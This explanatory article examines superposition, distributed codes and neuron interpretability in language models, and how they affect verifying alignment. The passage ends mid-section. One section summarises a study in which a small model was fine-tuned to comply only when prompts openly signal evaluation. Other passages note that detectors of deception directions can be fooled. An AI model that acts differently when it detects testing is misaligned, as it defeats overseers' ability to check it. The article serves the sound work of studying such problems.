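# Distributed Representations, Modularity and the Difficulty of Verifying AI Alignment

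## What is a distributed representation, and what would it take to verify alignment?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. The language models behind current chatbots and coding agents are neural networks. AI alignment means that a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Developers can read every number in their model, but they cannot look up whether it is aligned. This is partly because networks usually spread each piece of knowledge over many numbers and use each number for many pieces of knowledge, which researchers call distributed representation. AI safety researchers do not yet know how much this makes a model harder to check, or whether a network made of separable parts would be easier to check.

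### The parts of a transformer

A network's weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay fixed from one input to the next. Its activations are numbers it computes from a particular input. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes a network as a set of simple units, each with an activation, in which the influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection between them. This description still fits. The receiving unit typically adds up these influences and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron is a unit in a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output.

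Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, which is just a list of numbers. Attention layers then move information from one token's vector to another's, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons, work on each vector separately. The layers do not hand their output straight to one another. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back in. After *L* layers the stream is therefore a plain sum:

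$$r_L = \text{starting vector} + \text{output}_1 + \text{output}_2 + \dots + \text{output}_L$$

A last step converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

The stream has few dimensions for the number of neurons that use it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, then, the layers so far contain about 100 neurons per dimension that can write to the stream, and the remaining layers contain about 100 per dimension that can read from it.

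Neurons are also more natural units to study than coordinates of the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's activation separately. The stream's coordinates are arbitrary in theory. If you rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary, and *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. Partly because the stream can be rotated this way, researchers often treat a feature (a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents) as a direction in the space of activations, which may or may not line up with any single neuron.

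### Local and distributed codes

The terms "local" and "distributed" representation come from connectionism, a movement in 1980s cognitive science that modelled thought with networks of simple units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity, and distributed if it represents each entity as a pattern of activity over many elements, with each element taking part in representing many entities.

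They had practical reasons for preferring the second scheme. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If it represents chimpanzees and gorillas as similar patterns over the same units, the new fact carries over to gorillas automatically, which would not happen if each animal had its own unit and only the chimpanzee unit's connections changed. Distributed codes can also be more precise. Suppose each of *n* units switches on when a dot falls inside its own circular zone of a plane. Large overlapping zones locate the dot better than small ones, because the dot must lie where all the active zones intersect. In a space of *k* dimensions the accuracy grows as $n r^{k-1}$, where *r* is the radius of the zones, so doubling the radius in six dimensions multiplies the accuracy by 32. Large zones fail, however, when many dots are crowded together.

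Distributed representations make a network's contents hard to inspect. Each connection helps to store many patterns, and an inactive pattern has no location; the weights only make it possible to re-create the pattern. Hinton and colleagues concluded that nobody can point to the place where the memory of a particular item is stored.

Smolensky hypothesized that if concepts are patterns over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns, then a complete, formal and precise description of the system will generally be feasible only at the level of units. A description in terms of concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate. He proposed this for human intuition and said the article would not argue for its scientific merit, so it is not an established result about language models. But if something similar holds for them, alignment is hard to verify, because a claim like "This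 model does not deceive its users" is about concepts, while the only exact description available is a list of weights.

A representation is distributed only in relation to something else. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define "distributed" as a many-to-many relationship, for instance between concepts and neurons, and compare it to calling an object "moving", which also depends on a reference point. The same network can be distributed with respect to objects and local with respect to their colours. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* argues that almost all representations have both aspects, depending on which properties of the data one considers. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, thought the two terms classified representations so poorly that the field needed a better taxonomy.

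### Coloured shapes in four neurons

A small example shows what the old pair of terms obscures. Olah (2023) took it from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe for *Distributed Representations*, and this is a shortened version. Four neurons, A to D, represent coloured shapes, and each is either on (1) or off (0). In the attribute code, A means red, B blue, C circle and D square.

| Object | One neuron per object | One neuron per attribute | Dense code |
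|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1000 | 1010 | 0011 |
| Red square | 0100 | 1001 | 1100 |
| Blue circle | 0010 | 0110 | 0110 |
| Blue square | 0001 | 0101 | 1001 |
| Objects that fit, one at a time | 4 | 4 | 16 |

A code with one neuron per object is easy to read. It can show two objects at once, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to any selection of objects. But it needs a separate neuron for every combination of features, so ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 neurons.

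One neuron per attribute brings that down to 20, and each neuron keeps its meaning whatever the others do. But a red circle and a blue square shown together switch on the same four neurons as a red square and a blue circle. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem, since the code does not record which color goes with which shape. A second form of the problem is that no neuron in the next layer can respond to red circles and blue squares while ignoring red squares and blue circles. Each pair uses each of the four neurons once, so any set of weights gives both pairs the same total. Both members of one pair therefore cannot lie above a threshold while both members of the other lie below it.

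The dense code fits sixteen objects into four neurons, enough for four colours times four shapes. But the two red patterns together turn on each neuron once, as do the two blue ones, so by the same arithmetic no weighted sum of the neurons can pick out red. Single neurons can also mislead. Neuron C is on for both circles and off for both squares, so anyone who tested only these four objects would label it a circle detector. But C is on in eight of the sixteen patterns, and only four of the sixteen objects are circles, so when all the patterns are in use, at least four objects that are not circles also turn it on.

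Olah argued that Thorpe's codes, which look like points on a scale from local to distributed, reflect two separate strategies: composition, in which independent features combine to describe an object, and superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. There is a tradeoff between them because *m* binary neurons have only 2ᵐ patterns. Representing every combination of *n* features takes 2ⁿ patterns, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If only one item occurs at a time, the neurons can represent 2ᵐ items, but decoding them takes a nonlinear step. A code can mix the two strategies when only a few features occur together. In Thorpe's mixed code, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape.

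The two strategies are very different for someone checking a network. With composition, the checker has *n* parts to understand, however many combinations they form. The parts also exist under superposition, but the checker can't find them by looking at neurons one at a time.

In current interpretability research, "superposition" usually means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, following *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). This is easily confused with an older meaning. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) quotes Smolensky's 1990 definition, by which a network uses superposition if its representation of "A and B" is the sum of its representations of A and of B. In the paper's test, a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball came close to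 its activations for a picture of both. This additivity is closer to what Olah calls composition than to what he calls superposition.

### Four properties that come apart

Discussions of unreadable networks tend to conflate four properties. "Distributed" describes how concepts map onto neurons. "Superposed" describes how the number of features compares with the number of dimensions. "Polysemantic" describes a single neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things. "Non-modular" describes a network with no parts that are densely connected inside, sparsely connected to the rest, and have a job that someone could describe separately.

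A code can be distributed and polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons that allow negative activations represent red as (1, 1) and blue as (1, −1). Each colour uses both neurons and each neuron serves both colours, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and a 45-degree rotation gives each colour its own axis. Olah sets this case aside as trivial, but it matters for diagnosis because it shows that a polysemantic neuron does not prove that features outnumber neurons. The converse does hold, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, because the pigeonhole principle forces neurons to be polysemantic when there are more features than neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes polysemanticity as a mismatch between the axes that the architecture supplies and the directions that training picks, and adds that this need not be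 a training failure.

Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons to be polysemantic, such as in the residual stream, and it can occur without a distributed code. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions, with each feature absent 80% of the time. The four most important features formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If the axes are aligned with those pairs, each of the four features lies on a single coordinate, and each coordinate holds two features.

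Modularity is a separate property from whether a representation is distributed. Hinton and colleagues expected networks to use distributed representations within separate modules. In their network for "chimpanzees like onions", one group of units represents who does the liking and another represents what they like, and within each group every animal or food is a pattern over all the units. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". The opposite case is a network with one labelled unit per concept, in which activity spreads from each unit to its neighbours, so no part works independently. They warned that a person who had wired up such a network by hand might only think they understood it, because its behaviour depends on the whole pattern of influences between units. A network with interpretable neurons therefore may not have separable parts, and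 a network with separable parts may still be hard to interpret within each one. Whether trained networks have such parts has to be measured.

### Testing, auditing and verifying

A test runs a model on chosen inputs. An audit is a time-limited search for hidden problems, using tests, inspection of the model's internals, or both. Verifying a property means establishing that it holds in all relevant cases. One confirmed violation refutes a claim that a model never does something, but no number of runs without a violation establishes it.

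Evidence between those extremes varies in strength. From roughly weakest to strongest, an assessor might report that tests found no failure, that inspection found no failure, that a detector with a known error rate raised no alarm, that a complete account of the mechanism contains nothing harmful, or that a proof rules out the harm.

If a model passes *n* independent test cases drawn from the same distribution as real use, with no failures, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. With 10,000 cases, that limit is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion requests. The weak assumption is that the tests match real use, because a model may behave differently when something in the input marks it as a test.

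Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes this worry. Let θ be a hypothesis about a model's alignment, and let P_θ be the distribution of everything an evaluator could observe under a given evaluation if θ were true. The evaluation verifies θ only if no rival hypothesis θ′ yields the same distribution. Finite testing fails this standard when the model can detect that it is being tested, because a model that always complies and one that complies only under evaluation produce identical data. This result is unsurprising given the definitions, and it depends on the model being able to detect evaluation. To show that such a case can arise, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, to comply perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the signal was only implicit. Because this split was deliberately trained,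 the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro concludes that closing the gap would take information beyond inputs and outputs, but does not conclude that tests are useless.

Examining a model's internals supplies such information, but a search that finds nothing is evidence only about what it covered. A positive result can also mislead. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an analyst who checks whether a model's activations point in the same direction as in known cases of deception. Under superposition, unrelated features overlap, so the activations may match even when the model is not being deceptive.

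A detector with measured error rates lets us estimate how likely a model is to be misaligned after it passes the test. Suppose a detector catches 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If one model in ten is misaligned, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1.2%. This estimate depends on the initial guess of one in ten and on the 90% detection rate, which has to be measured on models with known problems. That rate may not apply to a new model, whose problem may be hidden in a different way.

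A complete account would not depend on known cases. Elhage and colleagues argued that establishing that a network will never do something requires a list of all its features, because only then can one make claims about every feature and begin to rule out whole kinds of circuit (a circuit is a set of components that together carry out some computation). In a network with one feature per neuron, the list of neurons is that list. Under superposition, researchers must first find the features, without knowing how many there are. A partial list, or one that holds only for a narrow range of inputs, is not enough to establish that the network will never do something.

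Proof is the highest grade of evidence because it covers every case in its scope, including those nobody thought of. But the grades only rank evidence for the same property, so a proof of something trivial may be worth less than a good test of something important. A proof also requires an exact statement of what is to be proved.

### Why alignment is hard to state

Some properties can be stated precisely in one line. For example, "for every input *x* in the set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies between *a* and *b*" refers only to inputs, outputs and two limits. Its meaning is clear, though it may be very hard to prove for a large network.

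There is no agreed way to write down what alignment requires. Santos-Grueiro deliberately leaves the form of the hypothesis open and mentions a reward function, a preference ordering over outcomes, and a set of rules as candidates. These are not interchangeable. A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, while an ordering only ranks them. Rules forbid some acts and don't address the rest, so a proof that a model obeys its rules doesn't show what it does in cases they don't cover. Whichever form one picks, somebody must translate the developers' intentions into it, and those intentions are incomplete for situations nobody foresaw.

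Alignment also covers a wider range of cases than an output bound, which holds over a set of inputs that one can describe in advance. It concerns every possible course of interaction, and often the consequences. For example, whether deleting a file is helpful or destructive can depend on facts about the world that appear nowhere in the model or its input.

The last difficulty also depends on how the network represents concepts. A model deceives its user, roughly, when it represents a claim as false internally and asserts it anyway. A false statement alone isn't enough, because the model may simply be wrong. If the network had one neuron per concept, a formula for "the model never deceives its user" could refer to the relevant neuron. In a distributed network, the formula has to specify a pattern of activations that counts as "represents this as false", and someone has to find that pattern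 before there is anything to prove. If they choose the wrong pattern, the specification is wrong, and proving that the model satisfies it won't reveal the mistake.

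## Why do networks store more concepts than they have neurons?

The best-known answer is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, set out in 2022. They started from the fact that most things worth representing are absent from most texts. They used themselves as an example. Language models had learned about several of them, though their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would almost always be inactive. According to the hypothesis, training instead packs many rare features into the same dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly, which causes occasional errors. The network then works like a noisy version of a much larger network with one neuron per feature.

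Other researchers had suggested this before. Elhage and colleagues added a demonstration, in networks small enough to understand completely.

### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues invented data whose features they knew. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with some fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* squeezes the list into a vector *h* = *Wx* with only *d* dimensions, where *d* is smaller than *n*. The model then tries to rebuild the input:

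$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature *i*. To read that feature, the model takes the dot product of *h* with the same direction, adds a bias $b_i$, and replaces a negative result with zero. The dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$ therefore measures how much feature *j* leaks into the reading of feature *i*, which researchers call interference. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

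$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum rewards the model for representing a feature, and the second penalizes every overlap, whether positive or negative. The best solution gives the *d* most important features directions at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, a negative leak into an inactive feature adds no error, because the ReLU sets the reading to zero. A negative bias also removes small positive leaks, but it weakens the true signal.

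In one experiment, the model had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When all features were always active, the model stored the five most important and did not store the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in shared dimensions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and in the sparsest data even the most important ones did.

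### Ignored, sharing, or alone

Two features and one dimension are enough to show why. Suppose A and B are each active with probability *p*, independently, and have the value 1 when active. A has importance 1 and B has importance *I*. The model has three sensible options:

| Option | When it fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Store only A | B is active | $I p$ |
| Store only B | A is active | $p$ |
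| Store A as +1 and B as −1 | Both are active and cancel out | $(1 + I)\,p^2$ |

If B is a tenth as important as A, the model does best to ignore B when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%, and to let the two share the dimension when *p* is lower. If B is ten times as important as A, B gets the dimension to itself above 9% and shares it below. When the two are equally important, sharing is better whenever *p* is under one half, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. These thresholds are slightly lower if the model can fill in the average value of a dropped feature. So as features become sparser, those that were ignored start to share dimensions, and so do those that had dimensions to themselves. A feature keeps its own dimension if it is important enough relative to the features it would share with, or common enough that collisions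 would cause large errors.

The best option changes abruptly where two of these losses cross. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and found the same three regions with sharp borders. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the case in which all features are equally important. It distinguishes a phase without superposition, a partial phase in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions but leaves some out, and a full phase in which it stores them all.

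### Three features in two dimensions

Opposite directions are the simplest way to share, but not the only one. Take three features, A, B and C, and give them unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −1/2. With no bias, the readings are:

| Active features (value 1 each) | Readings of A, B, C before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
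| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, it is recovered exactly. If two are active, each is recovered at half strength, because each subtracts a half from the other. If all three are active, they cancel completely, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

If each feature is active 1% of the time, two or more are active together in about 0.03% of inputs, and the expected squared error is about 0.00015. Dropping the third feature to avoid interference between the other two would raise the error to about 0.01, roughly 65 times as much. If each feature were active half the time, dropping one would produce less error than keeping all three.

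When only A and B are active, the vector still contains enough information to recover both. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* shows this with red, green and blue as the three directions. Dark red and salmon pink land on the same point of the plane, but salmon contains all three colours, so it is ruled out if at most two can occur at once. Under that limit, every point matches exactly one mixture. The simple readout gives half-strength values because it looks at each feature separately and does not use the fact that few are active. A neuron in the next layer has a similar limitation, since it also takes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function.

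Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets by comparing its own length with its overlaps. When every direction has length 1, their measure is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the feature itself, so each feature in the triangle gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension, and the three together use exactly two dimensions. When the researchers trained models on large numbers of equally important features, the values clustered at 2/3, 1/2 (opposite pairs), 3/4 (tetrahedra), and a few other fractions that match regular shapes. They suspected that this tidy geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model.

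### Why wide layers have room

A plane is cramped. For *n* unit vectors in *d* dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

This lower limit, the Welch bound, equals 1/2 for three vectors in a plane, so the triangle is the best possible arrangement. When *n* is much larger than *d*, the limit is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

Two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions usually overlap very little, because their dot product is a sum of *d* small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. The chance that this overlap exceeds ε in size is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$, so we can draw about $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ random directions before expecting even one pair to overlap by more than ε. With 10,000 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 70 billion directions. With 1,000 dimensions and the same tolerance, the formula guarantees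 only about 12, so the exponential growth helps only when a layer is wide enough for the tolerance.

Small overlaps add up, however, when many features are active together. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that with *k* active features in random directions, a typical reading is off by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For 100 active features in 10,000 dimensions, this is 0.1. But if the layer stores a million features, the worst of the million readings will be off by about 0.5, which makes an absent feature look half present. Adding features therefore requires some extra width, though only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

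Guaranteeing a correct reading on every input requires a larger width, because some combinations of active features make all the leaks add up. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if one fixed weighted sum must read each feature accurately whenever at most *k* features are active, the width has to grow almost as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the fewest features that explain the whole vector needs a width of only about $k \log(n/k)$. They also found that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each weighted sum barely reduces the required width.

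*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* found a similar gap for the toy model's own readout. The readout can identify the active features in nearly all random combinations of up to roughly $d/\log n$ features, but it can do so in every combination only when there are at most about $\sqrt{d}$. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, these limits are about 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors. When the number of active features is between these limits, random tests would almost always pass even though some combinations fail.

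An attacker can search for inputs that make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues let an adversary change each input to a toy model by up to a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes. They were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks this explains.

### Storing features and computing with them

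So far the network has only stored features and read them back. A useful network must also compute new ones, such as "this text is in French and asks a question", and computing features requires much more capacity than storing them.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. With separate circuits, each feature would need two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network handled more than 20 by sharing neurons between them. One method of sharing used unequal weights. For example, a neuron might receive feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and pass its activation on to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. When B is −1 and A is 0, B's output is correctly 1 and A's is 1/4 instead of 0. When A is 1 and B is 0,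 A's output is correctly 1, but B's is 4 instead of 0. To correct this larger error, another neuron strongly inhibits B's output whenever A is active, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied the larger task of computing the logical AND of every pair in a set of yes-or-no features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which for 1,000 features means 499,500 neurons. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it switches on when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair gives an estimate of their AND. Other active features sometimes switch on the same neurons, but averaging keeps that error small as long as few features are active. The number of neurons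 needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of features if the input features have separate axes, and roughly with the square root of the number of features if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

These results concern very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic factor alone, $(\log_2 n)^8$, is about 25 billion for a million features. A million features have 500 billion pairs, so the saving is much smaller than it appears from the formula, and may disappear once the error tolerance is included.

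Small errors would also build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that reduce the errors in the stored features. They argue that a network of width *d* can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit on how many ANDs a network can compute. Suppose an architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of *F* different ANDs, depending on how we set its weights. A single set of *F* ANDs has *F*! orderings, and each needs its own setting, so the weights must hold about $F \log F$ bits. A network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has about $n^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *F* cannot exceed roughly $n^2/\log n$. For 10,000 neurons per layer, this is around ten million,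 ignoring constants, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit. A network designed for one particular list may exceed it, because the proof only covers architectures that must be able to compute every such list.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the two capacities, about $d^{1.5}$ and nearly $d^2$. It notes that Adler and Shavit's construction applies a threshold after every stage, while Hänni and colleagues work with approximate values. Shi and colleagues warn that exact versus approximate readout does not by itself explain the difference in capacity, since the tasks also differ.

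Li and colleagues have since worked out exact constants for a simpler setting, in which a single layer of threshold units reads the AND of every pair of features from one stored vector. For a million features with 20 active at a time, their leading-order formula gives about 3,200 dimensions for every answer to be right with high probability. This counts only the width of the stored vector, and each AND still has its own readout unit. They also found that keeping the average number of errors near zero can take more width than making an error-free result very likely, because the ANDs share features, so a rare bad case produces many errors at once and raises the average.

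None of this shows that ordinary training finds such solutions, and small experiments have given mixed results. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the result beat a baseline that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the advantage disappeared when they removed a side effect of the set-up that mixed the features. Without this mixing, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a network that handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they penalized the fourth power of the error instead of the square, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. Whether a network learns to compute in superposition can therefore depend on details of its training objective.

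### What an inspector would face

If the hypothesis holds for a large model, an inspector cannot give each neuron a fixed meaning. A neuron that responds to ten features can have the same activation when one is strongly present as when several are weakly present, and the inspector can distinguish these cases only by looking at other neurons. The inspector must therefore work with directions, and must infer them from activations because nothing in the architecture marks them. Finding one direction does not help much with finding the next, because the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues point out that removing one direction from the activations also removes parts of others. Without superposition, the inspector could remove each known direction and search what remains.

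*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the true list of directions can be distinguished from the alternatives. If activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed list, and the data show every combination, then any other equally efficient list that reproduces the activations must use at least twice as many directions for some input. An inspector would still have to know that real activations meet these conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which learn such a list from a model's activations, can reconstruct the activations well without finding the right directions.

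Being able to read a feature from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that the AND of every pair of inputs can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, although nobody trained the layer to compute them. A model has to represent deception to understand novels or fraud cases, so an inspector would not usually hope to find that feature absent. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the useful claim is that deception features play no part in certain circuits, which requires knowing both the features and the connections between them.

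In the toy model, features that often occurred together tended to get nearly perpendicular directions, while features that rarely occurred together tended to get overlapping ones. Someone who studied a model on only one topic might therefore see almost no superposition and think the model is simpler than it is.

Researchers dispute how far any of this applies to real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably carry over from their toy models, but were much less sure about the geometry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as the rotated colour code showed. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that such neurons can also form when every feature could have had its own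 dimension, because random starting weights sometimes assign two features to one neuron and training may never separate them. Direct studies of neurons in current models, published in 2026, differ on how many have a single readable meaning.

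## Can the neurons of current language models be read one by one?

Until recently, most interpretability researchers would have said that the neurons of language models cannot be read one by one. Their standard example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, described a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 on the researchers' rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

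Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. His employer, the startup Goodfire, sells interpretability and so gains if people accept the claim. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to evidence from outside the company, and there is a fair amount of it.

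### The car-and-cat neuron, reread

Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the early evidence. He contends that the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape that cars and cats share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The original case for superposition in Inception v1 was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. This is a serious objection, because spreading a feature over other neurons saves space only if the network later recovers it.

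Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, and in a larger version that neuron splits into several more specific ones. In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, a network short of dimensions drops features or packs unrelated ones together. So superposition looks like the wrong explanation for this image network's hard-to-interpret neurons. Language models have many more rare things to store, though, so the explanation has to be tested separately in them.

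Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up related uses as it develops. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. Knowing its history makes the neuron easier to explain, but nobody could have predicted its later uses at the "iy" stage, so a checker would still have to find each one by looking.

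### Two poles per neuron

Cammarata's best-known figure counts poles, of which each neuron has two. Many current language models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of their input, *g* and *u*, instead of one. The activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is close to zero when *g* is very negative and close to *g* itself when *g* is large. In the second case the activation is roughly

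$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

This is strongly positive when *g* + *u* is large and strongly negative when *g* − *u* is large. Each of these two signs is a pole, and each pole has its own direction in the neuron's input. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the two directions are nearly perpendicular, so they treat each neuron as two features.

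In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4%. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole. This is only loosely comparable with the 2023 figure of 1.7%, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all differ.

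The estimate also depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump, and one for the Titanic to other voyages and steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was "boat", which his tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. He warns against relying too heavily on the score.

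Other criteria can give a very different answer. *Darkness Visible* (April 2026) classes 27 neurons in one MLP layer as individually legible and about 3,040 as entangled. The 27 have routing functions, and the paper argues that the rest encode knowledge in a distributed form that is hard to read neuron by neuron.

To test how much activation strength matters, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using only a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. They scored each neuron or feature by how distinguishable its activating texts were. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the full range. So a neuron may have a single meaning only when it activates strongly.

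They also found that many features in the dictionaries were near-copies of single neurons. Across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these copies accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers, but there were few of them in early layers. They also reappeared more reliably than other features when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a new random start.

This helps explain an older result that points the other way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compared neurons in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. But that count weights all features equally, however rarely they are active. In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, near-copies of neurons make up 37.1% of the transcoder's dictionary but 82.8% of its activations. Equal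 weighting can't be the whole explanation, since the two studies used different kinds of dictionary. In the older study, 50 random neurons inspected by hand were also typically active in several unrelated contexts.

Even if a network's neurons are readable, it may have no neuron for the thing one wants to find. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the unit that best predicted the phrase and checked whether the text that activated that unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases when the units were transcoder features and for almost none when they were neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

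### Goodfire's tests

Goodfire presented its technical case in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts.

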